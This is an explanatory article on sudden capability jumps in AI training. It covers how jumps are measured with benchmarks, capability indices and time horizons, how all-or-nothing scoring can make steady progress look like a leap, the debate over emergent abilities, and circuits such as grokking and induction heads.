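# Sudden capability jumps in AI training: causes, forecasting and verification

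## What a capability jump is and how it is measured

A capability jump is an improvement in an AI system that is much larger than the earlier trend predicts for the same interval of training, scale or time. Jumps matter to forecasters, developers and governments because people have little time to prepare for a dangerous ability that arrives suddenly. A jump can come from a real change inside the system, but it can also come from how a test is scored or when a developer releases a model.

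### How developers build a system

A neural network starts out as a mathematical function with randomly chosen numbers, called parameters or weights. A large language model has billions or trillions of these. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that a training algorithm adjusts them so that the network becomes more likely to turn inputs into the desired outputs.

Training a language model usually has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns from an enormous body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. This stage produces the base model. In reinforcement learning, the model tries actions, such as writing a program or answering a science question, and the algorithm makes rewarded actions more likely. Developers then surround the model with software, often called a harness, that gives it tools such as a web browser or a place to run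 code. According to *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026), pretraining supplies the knowledge, later training lets the model access it, and the harness lets the model apply it. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives pretraining more of the credit and argues that the many other techniques mostly make use of an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a great deal of data.

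A training run is one continuous process of adjusting a network's weights. A training project is all the work that produces one system, including pretraining, later training, tools and testing, so one project may contain many runs. During a run, developers save copies of the network, called checkpoints, which they can test in sequence to find out when an ability appeared. The seed is the random starting point of a run. Repeating a run with a different seed changes the chance events, which helps separate a real effect from luck. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compared training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025, using several seeds because its test scores were noisy.

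### Three horizontal axes

Whether progress looks steep depends on the graph's horizontal axis. The axis may show training steps within one run, scale (model size, amount of data or computing power) across a family of models that share a recipe, or model release dates.

Meta's first LLaMA models illustrate the difference. Meta released four sizes on 24 February 2023, and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, later scored them on its general capability index (explained below). The 7-billion-parameter model scored 96, the 13-billion model 100, the 33-billion model 107 and the 65-billion model 110. The scores rise gradually when plotted against model size, but form a vertical line spanning 14 points when plotted against release date, because all four models came out on the same day.

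A hypothetical case shows the same for training steps. Suppose a model's score on some test rises by half a point a day through a 100-day run, from 40 to 90. The developer tests a checkpoint every evening and sees a straight line. Outsiders see only the previous release at 40 and the new one at 90, so the same progress looks to them like a sudden jump. The reverse can also happen. If every network of a certain kind learns a skill within an hour on the thirtieth day of its run, the developer's graph shows a sudden jump, but the record of releases doesn't, because every released model already has the skill.

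### Four measures of ability

Log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, is a model's average error in predicting the next token of a text. For a text in which the model has to predict N tokens, it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(\text{token}_i \mid \text{all earlier tokens})$$

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. Take Raschka's example sentence, "I really like chocolate", with invented probabilities. After "I", the model gives "really" a probability of 0.1. It then gives "like" 0.5 and "chocolate" 0.02. The negative logarithms are 2.30, 0.69 and 3.91, and their average is 2.30. Perplexity itself is e raised to that power, here 10, so the model was on average as unsure as someone choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Had it given "chocolate" 0.16, the log-perplexity would have been 1.61 and the perplexity 5.

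However, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning at all, so it misses capability gained that way. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes the difference largely to reinforcement learning. The measure is also hard to compare between developers. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that its scores change with the training data and with the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Patel and Han abandoned loss for their comparison because the models they compared had learned from different text.

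Benchmark accuracy is the share of questions in a fixed test that a model answers correctly. Guessing earns about 25% on a test with four options per question, and errors in the answer key can hold even a perfect model below 100%. Near either end of this usable range, a strong model and a weak one can get almost the same score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the early models GPT and GPT-2, which would both score 0% on the hard mathematics test FrontierMath, although GPT-2 is far more capable.

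Ho and colleagues got round this by joining many benchmarks into one scale, which became the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Their model of a test score is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

Here C is the capability of model m, D is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark respond to capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce the known scores. Because some models have scores on several benchmarks, the fit can put those benchmarks on a common scale, which lets the index compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark. The 2025 fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

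The published index rescales the result so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A single score means nothing by itself, as Epoch AI stresses, but a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. The index's weak point is its assumption that one number can describe a model, which Ho and colleagues accept is not strictly true. Their formula underrated some Claude models on a coding benchmark and overrated several on a test that involves images. The index also overstates a model's ability when developers have tuned the model to well-known benchmarks.

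The time horizon measures an AI agent's ability by how long the tasks it can complete take humans. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025). METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks. For each agent, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

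A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are typically several times faster on tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so an agent's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Horizons above 16 hours are unreliable when measured on METR's older task set. On newer and harder tasks, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measured horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, with a doubling about every 3.6 months. Analysts usually plot the logarithm of the horizon,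 so that steady doubling appears as a straight line.

### The size of a jump

Ten points on ECI and a fourfold rise in time horizon are hard to compare as they stand. Dividing each by its usual pace turns both into time:

$$\text{size of jump} = \frac{\text{measured value} - \text{value the trend predicts}}{\text{yearly slope of the trend}}$$

If an index has been rising by 15 points a year and a new model scores 10 points above the trend, the model is two thirds of a year, or 8 months, ahead. For time horizons, the lead is counted in doublings. A model with four times the predicted horizon is two doublings ahead, or about 7 months at 3.6 months per doubling.

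This way of counting has a longer history outside AI. AI Impacts used it to look for sudden advances in technologies such as ships and cotton gins, and its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives a worked example. A quantity that has been growing by 2 units a year rises from 600 to 800 in five years. That is 100 years of progress in 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts counts a point only if there are at least two earlier ones to set a trend. A sudden return to the old trend line after a century of stagnation does not count as a discontinuity. The group calls a discontinuity "substantial" only if it is ten years or more. That threshold is far above the jumps at issue in AI, which are measured in months, and the AI measures go back only a few years.

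The length of the lead depends heavily on which earlier trend the analyst picks. Epoch AI estimated that the best models gained about 8 ECI points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, so the slope of 15 in the invented example is close to the recent one. Against the older slope, the same 10 points would be a lead of 15 months.

Measurement error limits how small a jump can be detected. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, a score of 161.7, with a 90% interval from 159.0 to 164.9. That interval is as wide as about five months of progress at recent rates, so a small gap between two models may be measurement error. In *dprkay's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) looked at a METR graph of a related index for Anthropic's models and found gaps of 1.6 to 1.7 points between pairs of models that were presumably checkpoints of the same pretrained network.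 At that graph's slope of 29 points a year, such a gap equals about three weeks of progress.

### One-off jumps and trend breaks

A one-off jump raises capability once without changing the rate of progress afterwards, so progress runs parallel to the old trend with a constant lead. A trend break is a lasting change in the rate of progress. If the new rate is faster, the lead over the old trend grows for as long as that rate holds. The table below shows how a single 10-point jump and a doubling of the slope would each affect an index that stands at 100 and rises by 15 points a year.

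| Months later | Old trend | One-off jump | Trend break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 110 | 100 |
| 8 | 110 | 120 | 120 |
| 24 | 130 | 140 | 160 |

An observer who measures only at month 8 finds 120 in both cases and cannot tell which has happened. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, raises this worry about one strong result on agentic tasks, which might reflect an unusually large increase in training computing power that the developer could not sustain. The opposite mistake is also possible. Grace (2020), writing up AI Impacts' cases, judged that the leap in building height at Egypt's Pyramid of Djoser was just the start of a change in the growth rate. AI Impacts usually waits for two surprising points in a row before drawing a new, faster trend.

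Real data can contain both a jump in level and a change in slope. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) found that three out of four measures were best described by two separate lines, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The reasoning line starts higher and rises two to three times as fast. Pretraining loss also appears to have a break. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that log-perplexity in OpenAI's published record fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since.

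Statistical tests for breaks raise many false alarms. Ho and colleagues simulated a doubling in the pace of progress, and their method usually detected it within two or three months. But it also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that contained none, so they recommend it only as a prompt for closer study. Even a real break may come from one developer rather than the whole field. In the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), nostalgebraist separated the ECI record by developer and found that the 2024 speed-up came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. On this reading, each company sped up once, by a factor of about two, and the lead passed from one to the other.

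### Narrow systems, general methods and broad capability

A narrow system performs well on one kind of task, such as playing chess. A general method can produce many narrow systems. For example, DeepMind's AlphaZero applied one learning algorithm to chess, shogi and Go but trained a separate network for each game. A broadly capable system uses the same network for many kinds of task, including kinds its training did not target.

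A jump in one of these is not necessarily a jump in another. A chess program that suddenly beats every rival may be no better at anything else, and the jump would barely show up in ECI, since a highly specialised model can score low even if it is very good in its own field. Broadly capable models are also better at some tasks than others. The three measures on which Epoch AI found an acceleration emphasise programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration, although Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and allows no outside tools. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across the full range of economically valuable work.

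## Steady improvement that a test shows as a leap

A test score measures skill only indirectly, and many common scoring methods make steady progress look like a flat stretch followed by a steep climb. The effect is strongest for tasks that require many steps to all be right.

### Tasks with many steps

Suppose a task has L steps, an AI system gets each step right with probability p, and a mistake on one step does not change the odds on any other. The chance of getting two steps right is p × p and the chance of getting three right is p × p × p. For the whole task it is

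$$P(\text{success}) = p^L$$

If a task requires getting all 20 steps right, a system that gets 90% of steps right completes it about 12% of the time. At 95% accuracy per step, the system completes the task 36% of the time, and at 99%, 82% of the time. A nine-point rise in accuracy per step therefore raises the score on the whole task by 70 percentage points.

The same formula gives the number of steps, H, that a system completes half the time. Setting p to the power H equal to 0.5 and taking logarithms gives

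$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

This is about 69 steps at p = 0.99 and 693 at p = 0.999. When p is close to 1, H is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the task length. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this result in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that task length can keep growing exponentially while gains in accuracy per step shrink. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% looks small on a test of single steps, but it multiplies H by ten.

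The table below follows six generations of an imaginary system. Each generation halves the error rate of the one before.

| Generation | Error rate per step | Average wrong steps out of 20 | All 20 steps right | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 8 | 0.004% | 1.4 |
| 2 | 20% | 4 | 1.2% | 3.1 |
| 3 | 10% | 2 | 12% | 6.6 |
| 4 | 5% | 1 | 36% | 14 |
| 5 | 2.5% | 0.5 | 60% | 27 |
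| 6 | 1.25% | 0.25 | 78% | 55 |

The system improves steadily throughout, but the fourth column alone shows almost no success for two generations and then, a little later, two gains of about 24 points in a row. The last column roughly doubles each generation, so it would form a nearly straight line on a logarithmic scale. For the same reason, a time-horizon graph can stay straight while scores on tasks of one fixed length rise sharply.

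### When steps depend on each other

Real steps are not independent. Sinha and colleagues showed this with a task that required no planning and no outside knowledge. They gave language models a list that paired five-letter words with numbers. Each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have a correct total half the time after 69 turns, but even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns.

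To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors they put in, the worse the models did at turn 100. Larger models handled long records better than smaller ones did, but they were no better at handling records with errors. The researchers suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way tends to follow a string of mistakes with another mistake. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

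Reasoning also greatly increased the number of additions the models could do in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, failed at four, while R1, the reasoning model built on it, managed more than 100. R1 worked through the sum in a different way, so the scoring did not produce this leap.

Agents on realistic tasks also tend to make mistakes in clusters. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science. After a first mistake, agents solved the task in only 30.5% of runs. In the software and computer-use runs, a step was 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong if it followed a wrong step than if it followed a correct one. Some of that gap may arise because agents make more mistakes throughout hard tasks.

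Clustering does not always make long tasks harder than the simple formula predicts. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) compared ten models on tasks of different lengths. One of them, Qwen3 30B, solved 76% of short tasks but only 22% of tasks about four times as long, where the formula predicts 33%. But the ten models together averaged 76% on short tasks and 50.5% on long ones, a smaller drop than the formula predicts. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on such agents, accordingly treats independent errors as a useful baseline, not an established law.

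The ability to correct errors matters as much as the rate of making them. A system that gets 95% of steps right completes 36% of 20-step tasks. If it learns to catch and repair four out of five of its mistakes, its effective accuracy per step rises to 99% and its success rate to 82%, although it makes mistakes just as often. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly richer model, in which an error first contaminates the work and only later ruins it. At each step, the chance of a new error is 3%, and contaminated work has a 5% chance of failing for good. With no recovery, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. With a 25% chance of recovery at each contaminated step, about 60% do. These numbers are illustrative, not measured, but they show how a new habit of checking could produce a leap in results with no change in basic accuracy.

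In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), philosopher Toby Ord applied the same reasoning to METR's time horizons, with minutes of human working time in place of steps. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. The agent's 50% time horizon is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Under this model, the 80% time horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about one seventieth of it.

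In February 2026 Ord changed his mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a new analysis of METR's data in which the failure rate per minute falls as the task proceeds. The new curve has one more parameter, k:

$$P(\text{success}) = 0.5^{(t/T)^k}$$

Here t is the length of the task, T is the 50% time horizon, and k = 1 corresponds to a constant failure rate. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. METR's original paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), put 80% horizons at roughly a fifth of the 50% ones. That is shorter than a constant rate predicts, which fits a k below 1.

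A lower k makes the leap smaller. Suppose an agent's time horizon quadruples, from a quarter of a task's length to the full length. Its success rate on that task rises from 6% to 50% if the failure rate is constant (k = 1), but from 20% to 50% if k = 0.6.

This pattern does not necessarily mean that agents become more careful as they go along. Ord pointed out in 2025 that a mixture of easy and hard tasks also produces it, because the long tasks that agents complete are disproportionately the easy ones. The curve is least certain at the high success rates that much practical work requires. The formula above fits the existing data about as well as METR's own curve, but its 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long.

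### Similar questions and evenly matched rivals

A test can show a leap even if each question has only one step. Psychometrics, the science of measuring abilities with tests, describes the chance of a correct answer with the item response formula:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big)$$

This is the formula the Epoch Capabilities Index uses, applied to a single question instead of a whole benchmark. Ability is now written as θ, difficulty as b and sharpness as a.

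How steeply a benchmark's score rises depends on how widely its questions vary in difficulty. Suppose a = 2 and a model's ability rises by one unit a year. One test contains only questions of difficulty 5, and another has equal numbers of questions at every whole-number difficulty from 0 to 10.

| Ability | Score when all questions have difficulty 5 | Score when difficulties run from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
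| 3 | 2% | 32% |
| 4 | 12% | 41% |
| 5 | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | 88% | 59% |
| 7 | 98% | 68% |

Both columns describe the same steady improvement. If every problem in a benchmark is just out of reach for current models, scores are therefore likely to stay near zero for a while and then rise quickly.

METR's curve for time horizons has almost the same form and uses the logarithm of a task's length as the difficulty. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the slope averages about 0.6 per doubling of task length. At that slope, an agent's success rate on a task rises from 23% to 77% as the agent's horizon grows from a quarter of the task's length to four times that length. That growth takes four doublings, or a little over 14 months at the recent pace of 3.6 months each, so success on METR's tasks rises fairly gradually.

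In contests, the strength of the opponent plays the part of difficulty. The Elo system, which chess players use for ratings, predicts a player's average score against an opponent from the difference between their ratings:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_{\text{player}} - R_{\text{opponent}})/400}}$$

Suppose a program starts 400 rating points below a human champion and gains 200 points a year. Its expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, goes from 9% to 24%, 50%, 76% and 91%. The rise is steeper in matches of several games. If no game is drawn and the games are independent, the program's chance of winning a best-of-five match goes from under 1% to 9%, 50%, 91% and 99%. The public might see a program with almost no chance of winning a match become a strong favorite within three years, even though its rating rose by the same amount each year.

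### The dispute over emergent abilities

The question of how much scoring explains became pressing with emergence, the appearance in larger models of abilities that were near zero in smaller ones. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of cases. On a set of short sums, including three-digit addition, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero until it reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA until it reached 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models of about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models of 70 to 280 billion did much better.

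Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. As an example of experts misreading a flat curve, they cited GPT-3's chance-level scores on Word in Context, a test of word meaning. GPT-3's developers suggested that the architecture or training objective might be to blame, but Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the major redesign they had proposed.

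Wei and colleagues had already warned that a test which demands an exact answer may "disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence". On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, they found that the probability of the right answer rose as small models got larger, even while their accuracy stayed the same. But they thought scoring was only part of the explanation, because some jumps occurred on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer, and this probability did not show at what model size accuracy would rise sharply.

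A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made scoring the main explanation. They started from a scaling law in which a model's loss per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows. The probability of a correct token is e raised to minus the loss. If an answer has L tokens and all of them have to be right, then

$$\text{accuracy} \approx \exp\!\big(-L\,(N/c)^{-\alpha}\big)$$

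where c and α are positive constants. Plotted against the logarithm of N, this curve hugs zero and then climbs steeply, and longer answers delay the climb. The average number of wrong tokens changes much more evenly.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the choice of score can make steady improvement look like a leap. Four models of the GPT-3 family, with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters, multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. When only exact answers counted, performance on answers of four or five digits seemed to jump. The same outputs showed smooth improvement when scored by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to reach the correct answer.

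The researchers also wrote many more test questions. A model that answers one question in a thousand correctly will usually score zero on a 100-question test, so a small test can hide slow progress. With the larger question sets, even the smallest model scored above chance. The experiment is persuasive for these arithmetic problems, but the largest model was 26 times the size of the next largest, and four data points are too few to determine the exact shape of a curve.

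Schaeffer and colleagues then found that more than 92% of the BIG-Bench abilities Wei had labelled emergent appeared under just two scoring methods, exact match and multiple choice. Multiple-choice scoring is all-or-nothing even for a single step, because a model gets no credit until the right option becomes its first choice. This partly answers the objection about classification tasks. When the researchers rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, which uses the probabilities a model gives to the options, the jumps disappeared. They also deliberately produced a jump by changing how they scored a network that learned to reproduce images. Its average error improved smoothly, but it appeared to acquire the skill suddenly when they counted only images below a fixed error. They concluded that some of the reported cases of emergence were products of the analysis, not that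 emergence never happens.

One reply was that the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, researchers such as Jason Wei defend the original findings by arguing that a sum is either right or wrong, so a nearly correct answer is worth nothing. *Emergent abilities and grokking*, an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, gives the example of an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump grows steadily with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Measuring the height makes the improvement look smooth, but the athlete still has to clear the hurdle. Reasoning tasks are similar, since one wrong step can spoil everything after it.

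The essay also points out that people may not know how to break a task into simpler parts until someone has solved it. A smooth measure found only after a jump can help explain the jump but comes too late to predict it. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, made a related criticism in Quanta Magazine, that the work by Schaeffer and colleagues does not explain how to predict which measures will jump, or when. Someone who knew a future model's loss exactly would still have to work out which new tasks the model could do. The section on forecasting covers this problem.

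Another objection is that some jumps remain under smooth scoring. The best-known evidence comes from *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), which compared more than 30 models of different sizes, all trained on the same collection of text, by pretraining loss instead of size. Models with the same loss did about equally well, whatever their size. On eight of twelve benchmarks, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, the Chinese examination C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of a set of school mathematics problems), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise.

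Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, and the bend at a pretraining loss of 2.2 remained. This is good evidence that all-or-nothing scoring does not explain every flat stretch, but weaker evidence for sudden leaps, because performance climbed gradually after the threshold. They rescored only these two exams, not the mathematics problems, where many steps have to be right. The 2.2 threshold also holds only for their text and tokenizer.

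The debate continues over a narrower question. In its March 2026 slides, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2026), the ReFORM Reading Group at Stanford accepted the derivation but asked whether the abilities people care about are smooth functions of token probabilities at all. Schaeffer and colleagues had already allowed that scoring could explain some jumps and real abrupt changes could explain others. A jump that appears only under exact scoring is therefore poor evidence of a sudden change inside a model. If the jump remains under a continuous score, it needs another explanation, such as a circuit forming abruptly inside the network.

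### A threshold of usefulness

People who use AI systems also apply something like an all-or-nothing score, because they either hand over a job or do it themselves. Imagine a programmer who needs 60 minutes for a job. Delegating it to an agent takes 20 minutes of instructing and checking. If the agent fails, the programmer spends 40 minutes untangling the result and then 60 minutes doing the job by hand. The average time with the agent is

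$$20 + 100 \times (1 - \text{success rate}) \text{ minutes}$$

so the agent saves time only if it succeeds more than 60% of the time. Suppose the job has 20 steps and the agents are the last three generations in the first table. The fourth, with an error rate of 5% per step, costs the programmer 84 minutes. The fifth roughly breaks even. The sixth brings the time down to 42 minutes. Accuracy per step has risen only from 95% to 98.75%, but a tool that wasted time now saves it.

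Something similar may have happened to coding agents in November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, the software developer Willison (2026) recalls that he had not relied on Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, for daily work because he had to correct it too often for it to save him time. With Opus 4.5, the first result was generally right. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 models, released the same month, had a similar effect on its Codex agent. Many developers experimented with the tools over the December holidays and were ready to use them for real work by January.

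Willison calls this an inflection point, but he did not measure how much the models had improved, and the improvement may not have been small. Anthropic's announcement, which Willison quotes with approval, reported that tasks nearly impossible for Sonnet 4.5 a few weeks earlier were now within reach. The holidays also gave people time to discover what the agents could do, which would have made adoption look more sudden. On the other hand, Ord noted that Opus 4.5's time horizon was great at 50% reliability but only average at 80%. If developers needed roughly 80% reliability, METR's results would fit a model that was close to the existing trend and happened to reach the reliability they needed, though the data for any single model are noisy.

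## Skills that form abruptly inside a network

Researchers have traced jumps in a few skills to a circuit, a group of connected parts that carries out one computation, and followed the circuit's growth through training. The clearest cases come from networks small enough to analyze completely.

### Grokking

In grokking, a network memorises its training examples, shows no sign of generalising for a long time, and then quickly becomes able to answer examples it has never seen. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first reported this in a transformer with about 400,000 parameters, a small version of the type of network behind today's language models.

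The task was modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. The researchers used a clock with 97 positions and gave the network each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input revealed that 5 comes after 4. The network saw half of the possible division problems during training and had to solve the other half.

The network's accuracy on the training problems was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. On the unseen problems, it did little better than chance until about step 100,000 and needed almost a million steps to get nearly all of them right. Anyone who stopped the run at step 50,000 would have concluded that the network had memorised its half of the table and learned nothing about division.

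The delay depends heavily on the conditions. For another table, in which the network had to combine reorderings of five objects, removing 1% of the training data lengthened the median wait by 40 to 50% when data was already scarce. Accuracy on seen and unseen problems rose more or less together when data was plentiful. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, more than halved the number of examples the network needed to generalise compared with most other settings. The researchers left it out of the million-step run to show how late generalisation can begin. On some tables the network did not generalise at all, even when it trained on 95% of the entries.

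Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens during the wait. Their network had a single layer and learned addition on a clock with 113 positions from 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Accuracy on the unseen pairs shot up after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. By then the network was adding numbers by rotation:

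1. It turns each number into an angle. The number a becomes a rotation of a × k/113 of a full turn, for some whole number k.
2. It combines the angles for a and b into the angle for a + b, using the trigonometric identities taught in school. Rotations wrap around by themselves, as a clock does.
3. For each possible answer c, it rotates back by c and takes the cosine of what remains. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct sum.

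With a single frequency k, the closest wrong answer would score 0.998, which is hard to tell from the right answer's score of 1. The network therefore used five frequencies and added up their cosines, which all peak together only at the right answer. The error rose significantly when the researchers removed any one of these frequencies, but the network did slightly better when they removed every frequency except these five.

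Once they knew the method, Nanda and colleagues looked for it in earlier checkpoints. They measured the network's error when it was restricted to the five frequencies, and its error on training examples when those frequencies were removed. The second measurement shows how much the network still relies on memorised answers. For the first 1,400 epochs, the network only memorised. From epoch 1,400 to 9,400, the rotation circuit grew steadily, although the ordinary loss on both seen and unseen pairs stayed flat. Accuracy on unseen pairs jumped only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay removed the memorised answers. Rotation solves the training problems with smaller weights than a memorised list does, so weight decay pushes the network towards it throughout training. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, this network did not grok.

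The jump in accuracy was therefore real, but the circuit behind it grew over thousands of epochs. This growth is a precursor, a measurable change that comes before the ability. However, the researchers needed the finished network to know which five frequencies to look for, and they could not predict when the jump would come.

### Hidden progress on a puzzle without partial credit

In grokking, a memorised solution gets in the way. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) found a similar plateau in networks that trained on fresh examples at every step and so had nothing to memorise. In the task, called sparse parity, the network receives a string of random bits and must work out whether the number of ones in a few secret positions is odd or even. With 50 bits and three secret positions, there are 19,600 possible sets of positions. Even a guess with two of the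 three positions right predicts the answer no better than a coin toss.

Many kinds of network solved the puzzle with a sudden drop in error after a long stretch of apparent failure. Training does not appear to find the solution by trying settings at random. Random search sometimes succeeds early by luck, but no network did so in a million trials. The time to success also depended mostly on the network's starting weights and little on the particular examples it received.

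What happens instead is that training gives the weights on the secret positions a slightly stronger push than the others, and the advantage compounds. The process is easiest to follow in a simplified network that Barak and colleagues analysed. It divides the input into three groups with one secret bit in each, takes a weighted sum of each group and multiplies the three sums. Each secret bit's weight, w, grows at a rate equal to the product of the other two secret weights. If all weights start at 1, this gives

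$$\frac{dw}{dt} = w^2, \qquad w(t) = \frac{1}{1-t}$$

where t is training time, scaled so that w grows without limit as t approaches 1. The weights on all other bits stay at 1. Suppose there are 100 bits in each group. The secret bit then has to stand out against 99 others, whose sum is typically about 10 in either direction.

| Training time elapsed | Weight on each secret bit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
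| 0% | 1 | 50.0% |
| 50% | 2 | 50.2% |
| 80% | 5 | 53% |
| 90% | 10 | 66% |
| 95% | 20 | 94% |
| 97% | 30 | 99.6% |

Halfway through training, the weight has doubled but accuracy has hardly changed. Almost all the visible improvement comes in the last fifth of training. Barak and colleagues proved that, as inputs get longer, this kind of network comes to spend nearly all of its training time with an error of at least 49%. They found the same hidden progress in ordinary networks, where the weights moved gradually away from their starting values while loss and accuracy showed no improvement.

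### Induction heads

The best-known abrupt change in language models is the formation of induction heads. An attention head is a component that controls how much information each token receives from each earlier token. An induction head works with a second head to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text.

Suppose a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the word "Mrs" comes up again. A head in an earlier layer has already attached to each token a record of the token before it, so "Dursley" is marked as following "Mrs". The induction head, in a later layer, matches the new "Mrs" to that record and raises the probability of "Dursley". This is a general rule that works even on strings of random tokens, so it doesn't rely on memorized phrases. The induction head has nothing to match until the earlier head works, which may help explain why the skill appears so suddenly.

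*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training. It measured how well each model used the preceding text by how much lower its loss was on the 500th token of a passage than on the 50th. This gap was below 0.15 until the models had trained on roughly 2.5 billion tokens. By about 5 billion it had reached 0.4, where it stayed for the rest of training. Induction heads formed in the same window, which was only 1 to 2% of the run for the large models. Text repeats itself so often that the change appeared as a bump in the overall loss curve.

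The models also became worse at some predictions. When "Mrs Potter" first appears in the opening of the first Harry Potter book, they now predicted "Dursley" after "Mrs", the mistake expected of an induction head, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" twice before.

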